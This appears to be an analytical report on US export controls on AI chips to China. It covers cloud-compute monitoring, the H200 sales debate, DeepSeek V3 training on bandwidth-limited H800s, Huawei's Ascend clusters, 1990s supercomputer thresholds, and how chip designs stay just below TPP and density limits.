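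To control rented chips, a regulator has to know what the customer is doing with them as well as who the customer is. CSET advised BIS that the agency would have to find out whether someone was developing a large model on a cloud service, judge whether the model might have dangerous capabilities, and decide whether to act given who the customer was. CSET saw technical and policy difficulties at every stage.

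Cloud companies can do part of this without reading anyone's data. Ansari describes "know your customer" checks, which establish who owns a company, who runs it and why it wants the chips. A provider can also count each customer's hours of chip time and raise a warning near a threshold. But a customer can divide the work between several providers, none of which sees the total. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

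Scher and colleagues rely on people instead. For any training run above 10²² operations, inspectors from the United States and China would be on site and would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff would get supervised access to the training code and data. The chips would need no key, but insiders would have access to valuable secrets, which was one of the objections to escrow.

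Some dangerous work may also be too small to reach an aggregate threshold. CNAS (2024) pointed out that developers can use gaming chips to build specialised models fairly cheaply in the areas that worry BIS. A regulator could lower the threshold to cover these models, but would then have to collect information about many more harmless users.

### The case for fewer limits

Chip makers argue that export limits cost American companies sales and help their foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, their trade group, warned in January 2025 that the diffusion rule would cede strategic markets to rivals. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that May and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The companies have a financial interest in this argument, but Nvidia did lose money on the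 H20.

The association doesn't want adjustable mechanisms either. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, calling the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, the industry objects to tracking more because of cost or customers than because of engineering.

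The Trump administration's reasons for allowing H200 sales in January 2026 overlapped with the industry's. As Fudan University interprets the policy, a complete cutoff would push China to develop substitutes faster, while sales with limits on volume and performance could keep Chinese companies buying American chips but still behind. Officials also wanted more developers to use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Moving programs written for CUDA to another maker's chips takes a lot of work, so each sale makes the next one more likely.

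This argument supports selling China something, but not necessarily a chip as fast as the H200. The H20 also runs CUDA, and Lutnick had defended its sale on the same grounds. A faster chip adds to China's dependence only if buyers would reject the slower one. The argument also works only if Beijing lets companies become dependent, and China's restrictions on imports of both chips suggest it won't. Supporters of sales can plausibly reply that years of American controls taught Beijing to be wary, but lifting the limits wouldn't necessarily make it less wary.

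Opponents of the H200 decision thought it gave away too much. Fudan University summarises two of their criticisms. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and what users did with them. In his view, the sales could also substantially increase China's computing power, speed up its military modernisation, and reduce the market share of American products. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that exporting every newly eligible chip could narrow the American lead.

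The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that US policy has not settled what export controls should achieve or how to measure their success. H200 sales work against the goal of keeping China's total computing power low, but they might help keep Chinese developers on American technology. Deliveries in 2026 were too small to test the administration's hopes or its critics' fears.

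Congress has since moved towards tighter limits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban the sale of chips like the B200 to China for at least 18 months. The government could still approve H200 sales case by case.

### Telling a hospital from an army

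An H20 runs at the same speed in a hospital as in a military laboratory. The hospital cannot get a faster chip by proving that its work is harmless, and the laboratory can buy as many H20s as a hospital could. A control that treats the two differently has to get the distinction from somewhere:

| Control | What separates one user from another | What it requires after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Nothing | Nothing |
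| Fixed set | The size of the pod they bought | Secure chip identities, and possibly a key for replacements |
| Offline licensing | Whether the regulator renews their licence | A signing key and information about the owner |
| Aggregate threshold | Their total computing power, and sometimes their nationality or purpose | Customer records and inspections |

A size threshold can provide some control without much information about what the chips are for. Under the draft treaty, neither a hospital nor an army would need approval for eight H100s. Above the threshold, someone has to find out the chips' purpose, which depends on information, a key or an inspector.

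Raising a fixed limit can create a need for other controls. While BIS allowed only slow chips into China without a licence, it did not have to know much about each buyer. When it agreed to consider exports of the H200, it began imposing conditions on buyers because it could no longer rely on the chips being slow.

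## Whether many limited chips can replace unrestricted ones

Developers train large models on many linked chips, so a buyer who cannot get fast chips can try to link a larger number of slow ones. How well this works depends mostly on which of the chip's speeds the limit reduces. A slow link between chips affects only the time they spend exchanging data, and programmers can arrange for much of that exchange to happen while the chips calculate. Low computing power slows every calculation, and the buyer can make up for it only with more chips.

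### Dividing a training run

A neural network processes data in a series of layers, and developers can divide the work of training it in four main ways. Most large training runs combine several.

With data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. At the end of each step, the groups average their corrections so the copies stay identical.

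With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the chip with the next few. The chips exchange fairly little data, but those late in the line are idle at the start of a step, and those at the front are idle at the end. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles.

Tensor parallelism splits the grids of numbers inside each layer across chips. Each chip then computes only part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine the parts before any can continue.

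In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every such layer.

Tensor and expert parallelism put the heaviest load on the links between chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that both need frequent exchanges with little delay, while data and pipeline parallelism cause only modest traffic between servers. Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest.

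By a rough calculation, tensor parallelism moves far more data between chips than a pipeline does. Each layer of DeepSeek's V3 model produces about 7,000 numbers per token, which is about 57 megabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number. A chip in a pipeline sends this much to the next chip once, and sends a similar amount back once when the corrections return. With tensor parallelism, chips normally combine a block of this size four times per layer, which makes 244 exchanges and about 14 GB over the model's 61 layers. Sending 14 GB takes 31 milliseconds at the H100's 450 GB/s in one direction, and 70 milliseconds at the H800's 200 GB/s.

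### A slow link compared with a slow processor

Suppose each training step takes 10 milliseconds of computing and requires each chip to send 1 GB. The transfer takes 2.2 milliseconds on the H100 and 5 on the H800. If the chips stop computing while they send, the step takes 12.2 milliseconds on the H100 and 15 on the H800, about 23% longer. If they can compute and send at the same time, the step takes 10 milliseconds on both, despite the H800's slower link.

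Overlap stops being a complete remedy once sending takes longer than computing:

| Data sent per step | H100, no overlap | H800, no overlap | H100, full overlap | H800, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 12.2 ms | 15 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 3 GB | 16.7 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| 6 GB | 23.3 ms | 40 ms | 13.3 ms | 30 ms |

A program takes at most 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100. That limit applies to a program that only sends data, because 450 ÷ 200 = 2.25. Any real program also computes, which the H800 does just as fast as the H100, so its slowdown is smaller.

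The H20, by contrast, has a link as fast as the H100's but a TPP of 2,368 against the H100's 15,824, so matching one H100 at peak speed takes about 6.7 H20s. Arithmetic that takes 10 milliseconds on an H100 would take about 67 on an H20, and overlapping it with communication would not make the arithmetic any faster.

With data parallelism, a larger cluster of H20s can in theory match the speed of a cluster of H100s. The amount of data each chip sends per step depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips. If 6.7 times as many H20s share the same batch of examples, each can finish its share in the 10 milliseconds an H100 takes for its larger share, then send about as much data as an H100 would over an equally fast link. However, the larger cluster needs 6.7 times as much network capacity in total, and the batch has to be large enough to split among that many chips.

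Matching one H100 may take somewhat fewer H20s than the ratio of their peak speeds would indicate. Chips in large training runs often reach only about 40% of their peak. An H20 should spend less time waiting for data, because its memory and its link to other chips are fast relative to its arithmetic. If it reached 60% of its peak where the H100 reached 40%, about 4.5 H20s would do the work of one H100.

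### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-documented test of a link limit is the training of V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million.

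DeepSeek's engineers did without tensor parallelism because it was inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink connection (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). They divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline, spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and added data parallelism. Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more in memory, so they also had to reduce memory use.

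Expert parallelism still caused so much traffic that the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, and a simple program would have left them idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends and runs the computation for one batch during the communication for another. According to the technical report, this fully hides the traffic between experts and between pipeline stages behind computation.

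The engineers also reduced how much data the chips had to send. They used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones when sending tokens to experts, which halved that part of the traffic. They kept 16 bits for sending the results back, where accuracy mattered more. They changed the model so that each token could go to experts on at most four servers. The network carries a token to each of those servers once, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.

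The slower NVLink mattered less than its specification suggests because the network between servers was the tighter bottleneck. An H100 with the same network cards would have had that bottleneck too. Each chip could send only 50 GB/s to other servers over InfiniBand, a type of fast network, while NVLink carried about 160 GB/s in practice within a server. NVLink could therefore deliver each arriving token to 3.2 experts on average without falling behind. V3 sends each token to eight such experts, or two per server when it uses all four servers.

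During training, the solution used up to 20 of the H800's 132 computing units to move data, leaving fewer for calculation. Zhao and colleagues call the loss of NVLink speed significant and say that each server had eight fast network cards to compensate. This was not unusual, since Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight.

DeepSeek reports that its chips achieved about 44% of their peak 16-bit rate when training V3. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, which it trained on unrestricted H100s. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. But Llama 3.1 was not a mixture of experts, so it avoided the heaviest traffic between chips. Nobody has published a run of V3 on H100s, which would be the proper test, but the two figures make a large loss from the slower link unlikely.

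SemiAnalysis reached a similar view before V3 existed. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and that these chips performed nearly as well as the unrestricted versions in real AI work. BIS had just dropped the link condition for much the same reason. V3 supports that judgement, although getting that performance took expert programmers and a model designed around the hardware.

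The export controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek could connect. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. That limit probably hurt the company more than the slower link did.

### The dispute over V3's cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people took it to be what DeepSeek had spent on developing the model.

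The chip-hours are plausible. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 386 trillion operations per second, or 39% of its peak, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster. The operation count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek, so the calculation can only show that its figures are consistent with each other.

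DeepSeek has not published its total spending, which remains disputed. At the 2025 H100 price of roughly $31,000 each, the 2,048 chips used for the run would cost about $64 million, more than ten times the reported cost of the run itself. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, including H20s, and had spent more than $1 billion on servers. Spending on that scale would weaken the claim that a small company can build a leading model cheaply, but it would not change the evidence about the link between chips, which comes from how one run performed on 2,048 limited chips.

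### What Chinese developers train on now

V3 is two years old, and its successors need more computing power. Incomplete evidence suggests that Chinese companies still do much of their training on Nvidia chips, some of them in other countries. Tencent's 100,000 rented chips in Southeast Asia, for example, outnumber the H200s that any one Chinese company is known to have imported. The remote access rule of November 2026 may force a change.

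The main domestic alternative is Ascend, a line of AI chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newest model, the Ascend 950DT, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). It wants them for running models. Huawei designed the chip with training in mind, but DeepSeek has no current plan to train on it, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), a report on the Phoenix portal that doesn't give DeepSeek's reason.

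Developers do some training on Ascend chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, an earlier chip. Post-training follows the main run and teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. It took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, although developers have since put more computing into it. The result shows that a thousand of Huawei's chips can work together on a very large model, but it is weaker evidence that they can handle a main run of several months.

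### Huawei's larger clusters

Huawei offers a useful test because it has tried to make up for slower chips by linking many more of them. Its chips are limited by the manufacturing available to the company, not deliberately slowed to satisfy BIS as export variants are.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips and fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips. The Huawei system performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, against about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's. Each 910C is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. The Huawei system also has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's and 2.1 times as much total memory bandwidth.

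Patel and colleagues estimate that CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 times as much per operation. Nvidia's rack draws roughly 120 to 145 kilowatts, so the 4.1 ratio would put CloudMatrix at about 500 to 600 kilowatts.

Part of that power goes to the network. Copper cables carry very fast signals only about a metre, so Huawei used optical links between racks, with 6,912 optical transceivers in each system. Nvidia announced a similar design for 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei seems to have made the design work. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that chips exchange data less than 3% more slowly between servers than within one.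 That makes tensor and expert parallelism practical over a much larger group of chips.

Running a DeepSeek model, the same engineers measured 1,943 tokens per second for each Ascend chip. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 for each H800. Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from serving real customers, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the chips are fairly close at this task.

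Huawei has since announced larger systems. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, describes the Atlas 950, which Huawei exhibited in the summer of 2026 with 1,024 chips and which can grow to 8,192. The next version will use the Ascend 960, a chip due in 2027, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The table compares each system's peak with that of the GB200 NVL72, assuming that Nvidia's chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16:

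| Huawei system | Chips | Peak, in quadrillion operations per second | GB200 racks with the same peak | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 (16-bit) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Ascend 960 system | 4,096 | 8,000 (8-bit) | 22 | 2.6 |

The last row compares a future Huawei product with an Nvidia product from 2024, the GB200. Still, the Ascend 960 would have a TPP of about 15,600, almost the same as the H100's.

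There are no comparable figures for the total electricity use of the two newer systems. Huawei claims that new optical units will save more than 550 kilowatts in the Ascend 960 system, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 draws. If optics alone can save that much, the whole system must use several megawatts.

High electricity use may not hold China back much. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips rather than power, and that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. In 2025 they found that Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers for its chips. It had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC through another company, enough for about 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, and had stockpiled memory from Samsung.

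Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 Ascend 910C systems in operation. If each has 384 chips, their combined peak computing power is about that of 300,000 H100s. But a shortage of advanced memory limits this year's output of the Ascend 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips, and DeepSeek may wait more than a year for its full order. The first 950DT cluster, a project worth about $150 million for foreign customers, began operating only in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

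Huawei has shown that many weaker chips can match a smaller number of stronger ones, as long as the buyer can get enough of them.

### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

The US government had already faced this problem with ordinary computers. In the 1990s it controlled exports of computers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Like TPP, this was a peak figure that exporters calculated from the design, and it gave more weight to operations on longer numbers. Computers above a threshold needed a licence for countries such as China and Russia. The government raised the threshold for civilian buyers there again and again:

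| Announced | Threshold (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last threshold was 27 times the first, after little more than six years.

Much of the reasoning for the first of these increases came from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the government by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. It compared the speed that important military work needed with the speed below which the government could no longer control sales. A computer is harder to control when it is small, cheap and common, and when its owner can add processors without the maker's help. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already beyond control, and that those of 7,000 Mtops would be by 1997.

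In 1998 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study for offering little empirical evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. It also noted that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

By then, people were building fast computers out of ordinary ones. Researchers working for NASA had linked 16 personal computers in 1994. In 1998 physicists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent about $150,000 on 70 off-the-shelf machines and built a cluster that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. A threshold for single machines cannot stop this, because each machine in the cluster can be well below it.

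The auditors eventually agreed that the control was failing. Their December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, cited clustering as a main reason why limits on individual machines no longer kept computing power from countries of concern.

But they did not consider clusters a perfect substitute for a single fast machine. In 2002 they criticised the increase to 190,000 Mtops partly because it would let countries of concern buy computers those countries had found difficult to build themselves. The two findings are compatible because clusters supplied plenty of computing power, but a single fast machine was easier to use and better for problems whose parts had to exchange data constantly.

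The clusters of the 1990s suggest that a performance threshold may not work if it ignores how many chips a country receives. Those clusters used processors that manufacturers sold by the million to homes and offices, so nobody could have rationed them. A government would have a much better chance of limiting how many advanced AI chips a country receives, because only a few companies make them and each chip costs thousands of dollars.

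### What the extra chips cost

Published figures can be used to estimate the cost of replacing H100s with H20s. Reuters reported in early 2024 that Nvidia was charging Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20. The H20 draws up to 400 watts and the H100 up to 700. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of a network for up to 16,384 chips at about $4,390 per chip. The table's failure figures are based on Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, and on the assumption that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips.

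| | 1,000 H100s | H20s with the same peak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 6,682 |
| Price of the chips | $31 million | $80–100 million |
| Price of the network | $4 million | $29 million |
| Power drawn by the chips | 0.7 megawatts | 2.7 megawatts |
| Interruptions per day | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The H20 cluster costs roughly three to three and a half times as much, not counting servers and buildings. Electricity adds little, since the additional 2 megawatts would cost about $1.4 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

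Failures and networking become bigger problems as clusters grow. Meta's cluster stopped about once every three hours. An H20 cluster with the same peak performance would have about 107,000 chips and, at the same failure rate per chip, would stop every 28 minutes. Its operators would have to save their progress very often and restart very quickly. A network of that size would also need another layer of switches, which raises the cost per chip. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a three-layer network for 65,536 chips costs about $7,500 per chip.

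In return for the expense, the buyer would also get a cluster better suited to running models after training, because the H20s would have about eight times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s they replaced.

Limiting a chip's computing power makes training more expensive but not impossible. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 668,000 H20s, and the chips alone would cost $8 to $10 billion. Nvidia's customers in China spent more than that in the financial year to January 2025, so they could have bought that many H20s by pooling their purchases, if Nvidia had been able to supply them.

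As unrestricted chips improve, it takes more limited chips to replace each one. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips had reached a factor of 23.6 before BIS changed its policy in January 2026, and that the change cut it to 3.54. These ratios match those of a chip with a TPP of about 56,000 to the H20 and the H200, respectively. At 23.6 to one, replacing 100,000 of the newest chips would take about 2.4 million H20s and cost $28 billion or more. A limit on computing power is a substantial obstacle if the government leaves it in place for several years, and a stronger one if the government also restricts the number of chips.

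A limit on the link between chips slows training much less. The H800's link limit could slow training by at most a factor of 2.25, and DeepSeek avoided most of that slowdown through programming, without buying more chips. A much tighter limit, like the 1 GB/s cap in the "fixed set" proposal, would be far harder to work around.

Slow links may matter more for running models than for training them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like V3, with its experts spread over many servers, could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for each user over a 50 GB/s network. Over the 900 GB/s links in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200. An operator with slow links can still serve more people by buying more chips, but each user will wait longer for an answer than they would with fast links.

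The same applies to a limit on memory bandwidth, such as the ceiling in the January 2026 rule. Twice as many chips can serve twice as many users, but to speed up a single answer, the operator has to divide the model between chips, which must then exchange results for every token. Extra chips can therefore make up for slow memory more easily if the links between them are fast, which the rule allows.

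## Whether a threshold can be written that chip designers cannot design around

Buyers can get around a limit by buying more chips, but this is expensive. A designer may be able to help them more cheaply by keeping a chip just below the threshold and making it fast at something the rule doesn't measure. Nvidia did this by slowing the links on the A800 and H800. BIS then rewrote its test to prevent a repeat, but Nvidia had a new chip, the H20, within weeks.

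### The H20 under the 2023 test

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1.3% below the 2,400 at which an exporter would have had to notify BIS. Notification also applies from a TPP of 1,600 if the performance density is at least 3.2, so Nvidia had to keep the density below 3.2 too.

The density depends on the die's area. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.45, which implies a die of 814 square millimetres. (This TPP is slightly above the usual 15,824, probably because Goujon and Kleinhans started from the chip's 8-bit rate, which Nvidia rounds differently.) The H20 uses the same die, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

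Nvidia's other products for China after October 2023 were just as close to a threshold:

| Chip | Measure that kept it outside | Chip's value | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP | 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |

A chip just below a threshold still complies with it, so a small margin doesn't prove that the threshold failed. The margin matters only if the chip can do what BIS wanted to prevent.

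The H20 largely gets around the 2023 rule for running models, because the rule limits computing power but not memory or interconnect bandwidth. A chip runs a language model in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each parameter it reads from memory for many tokens, so its computing power determines the speed. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read every parameter again for each token, so memory bandwidth determines the speed.

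The table applies this to a model with 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, serving one user at the chips' peak speeds:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Process a 1,000-token prompt | 0.08 s | 0.54 s |
| Write a 500-token answer | 11.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Both | 12.0 s | 10.5 s |
| Both, with a 10,000-token prompt | 12.7 s | 15.4 s |

The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as the H100 to process the prompt but still finishes first, unless the prompt is very long. It also loses its advantage when many people use the chip at once, because one pass through the memory serves all of them while the amount of arithmetic grows with each user. By the same rough calculation, the H20 generates text faster than the H100 for up to about 44 simultaneous users. With 100 users, it would need 54 milliseconds per token, while the H100 would need 24. Real systems also have to read separate stored data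 for each conversation, and this extra memory traffic somewhat favours the H20.

The H20 is similar on the rule's two measures to Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45. But the V100 reads its memory at about 900 GB/s, less than a quarter of the H20's rate, so the two measures are a poor guide to how well either chip generates text.

### A gaming card with fewer cores

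The RTX 4090 D was a simpler redesign. Nvidia's original RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense data, which gives a TPP of about 5,285. It has 128 working computing units. The 4090 D, the version for China, has 114, which at the same clock speed lowers the TPP to 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128, or about 4,707. Nvidia cut the card's computing power by 11% and left its memory bandwidth unchanged at about 1,000 GB/s.

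The RTX 4090 D would have failed the test for data-centre chips. It uses the same die as Nvidia's L40, which is about 608 square millimetres according to the Rhodium figures, so its performance density is about 7.7. A data-centre chip with that density and a TPP above 1,600 needs a licence, with a presumption of denial. The card avoided this because Nvidia designed and marketed it for gaming, and only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applied to such products.

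As a result, Nvidia could sell a gaming card in China with twice the TPP of its best data-centre chip for that market. The card is a poor substitute for the H20 in a large cluster, because it has a quarter of the memory bandwidth and no NVLink, but a buyer can still use it for AI however it is marketed. BIS knew the distinction was weak. Goujon and Kleinhans note that it asked for comments on how to define more precisely which chips count as "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

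### What performance density stops and what it rewards

BIS added a limit on performance density to stop makers from selling a restricted chip in pieces. At the H100's density, a TPP of just under 2,400 takes about 123 square millimetres of silicon. Without that limit, a designer could have spread the silicon of one H100 over seven small chips, each below the TPP threshold, and a buyer could have linked them together.

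Goujon and Kleinhans list the scores of several existing chips. With the H20 added, they show the limit at work:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Shipping data-centre chips to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notify BIS |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Neither |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |
| Google TPU v3 | 1,968 | 3.04 | Neither |

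Google's TPU v4, an AI chip from 2021, scores below 4,800 and falls in the upper tier only because of its density. In this respect the density measure works as BIS intended. Nvidia did not respond to the 2023 rule by making many small, fast chips.

But a designer can lower the density by using more silicon for the same work. A chip with the H20's TPP needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2. On a die of 400 square millimetres or less, the same TPP would put the chip in the upper tier. The H20 therefore uses nearly seven times as much silicon as the H100 for each unit of computing power.

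Large dies are also expensive to make. In an example from Goujon and Kleinhans, a wafer holds 600 dies of the A13, a phone processor, or 66 dies of the A100, which is about eight times larger. If each wafer has 20 random faults that each ruin a different die, the maker gets 580 good phone chips (97%) but only 46 good A100s (70%). Nvidia can reduce this loss by turning faulty H100 dies into H20s, since it has to disable much of the die anyway, but only as long as it has enough faulty dies.

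The wasted silicon makes computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers, which BIS may not mind, but the same factories supply American customers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that when supply is short, chips of the H100's generation compete with newer ones for memory, logic dies and packaging. A density limit that makes export variants use more silicon worsens that competition. Ning's 2025 thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, calls the regulations counterintuitive for chip architects, who normally try to get more performance from less area.

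Thresholds can also catch products that nobody meant to restrict. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes how the controls caught CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers, although BIS had left them off its list of chip types it meant to cover. A lower threshold would leave less room for redesign but would probably catch more unintended products.

### Searching for the best legal chip

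Nvidia adapted an existing die for the H20, so the chip doesn't show how well one designed for the rule from the start could perform. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied this in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*. They identified which chip features the limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density constrain, then searched compliant designs and estimated how fast each would run language models. Their optimised designs improved prefill by 4% and decoding by 27% over a restricted chip. That baseline seems to be a chip that the rules keep out of China. If so, a legal design could slightly outperform a banned one.

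The difference between the two gains makes sense, because prefill depends on the computing power that the rules limit. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) shows the effect more directly. It introduced LLMCompass, a simulator that estimates how changes to a chip's computing units, memory bandwidth and buffers affect its speed. Compared with the full version of the A100's die, one simulated design took 3.25 times as long at prefill but was only 0.1% slower at decoding, and it needed 57.8% of the area. Dividing the A100's TPP by 3.25 gives about 1,540, which is below the level at which the 2023 rule begins to apply. The layout of the units also matters, since the design with the largest cores was 30.8% slower at decoding and saved at most 7.7% of the area.

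Designers also have ordinary commercial reasons to build chips like this. *SPAD* (2025) proposes separate chips for prefill and decoding, starting from the H100 and cutting any component that adds cost but does little for the chip's task. It estimates that these chips could perform about as well as H100s at lower cost and power. A decoding chip needs little computing power, so a company could end up below the TPP threshold without trying to evade it.

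Ning and Wentzlaff also looked for better thresholds. Chips with the same TPP can differ widely in how fast they run a model, so TPP predicts that speed poorly. When they combined existing measures with limits on a chip's architecture, the range of results was, in the best case, 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical computing power alone. In a hypothetical example, if chips with the same TPP took between 10 and 52.4 milliseconds to generate a token, a range 42.4 times narrower would span one millisecond. A regulator with such a measure could set a threshold and know fairly well how fast a chip just below it would be.

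They also suggest using architecture to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. A rule could describe a design that is good for games and inherently limited at AI, instead of relying on how the maker markets the product. Under such a rule, Nvidia could not have made the RTX 4090 legal to export just by switching off a few units.

These results come from simulations of chips that nobody has built, so they can't establish what a design would cost to manufacture, how many dies would work, or whether a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip that a new rule could make unsellable. The search covered running AI models but not training them. The H20, a real chip, offers some support, since its memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's. But a narrower prediction today is a weaker guide to next year's designs, because designers would start working on whatever the new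 measure left out. If BIS capped the bandwidth of attached memory, for example, a maker could put more memory on the die itself. Aarne and Petrie, who propose technical thresholds for an international agreement, accept that such thresholds are always imperfect and recommend monitoring and renegotiating them.

### How far exportable chips were behind

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best American chip, the B300 from 2025, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export before the H200 decision, and 3.54 times afterwards. They calculate the same ratio of 3.54 for the 2022 rule.

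The two figures match because the H200 has the same computing power as the H800, the best exportable chip under the 2022 rule. The 2026 policy restored China's access to chips with that TPP, and the H200 also has the full-speed link and 43% more memory bandwidth than the H800.

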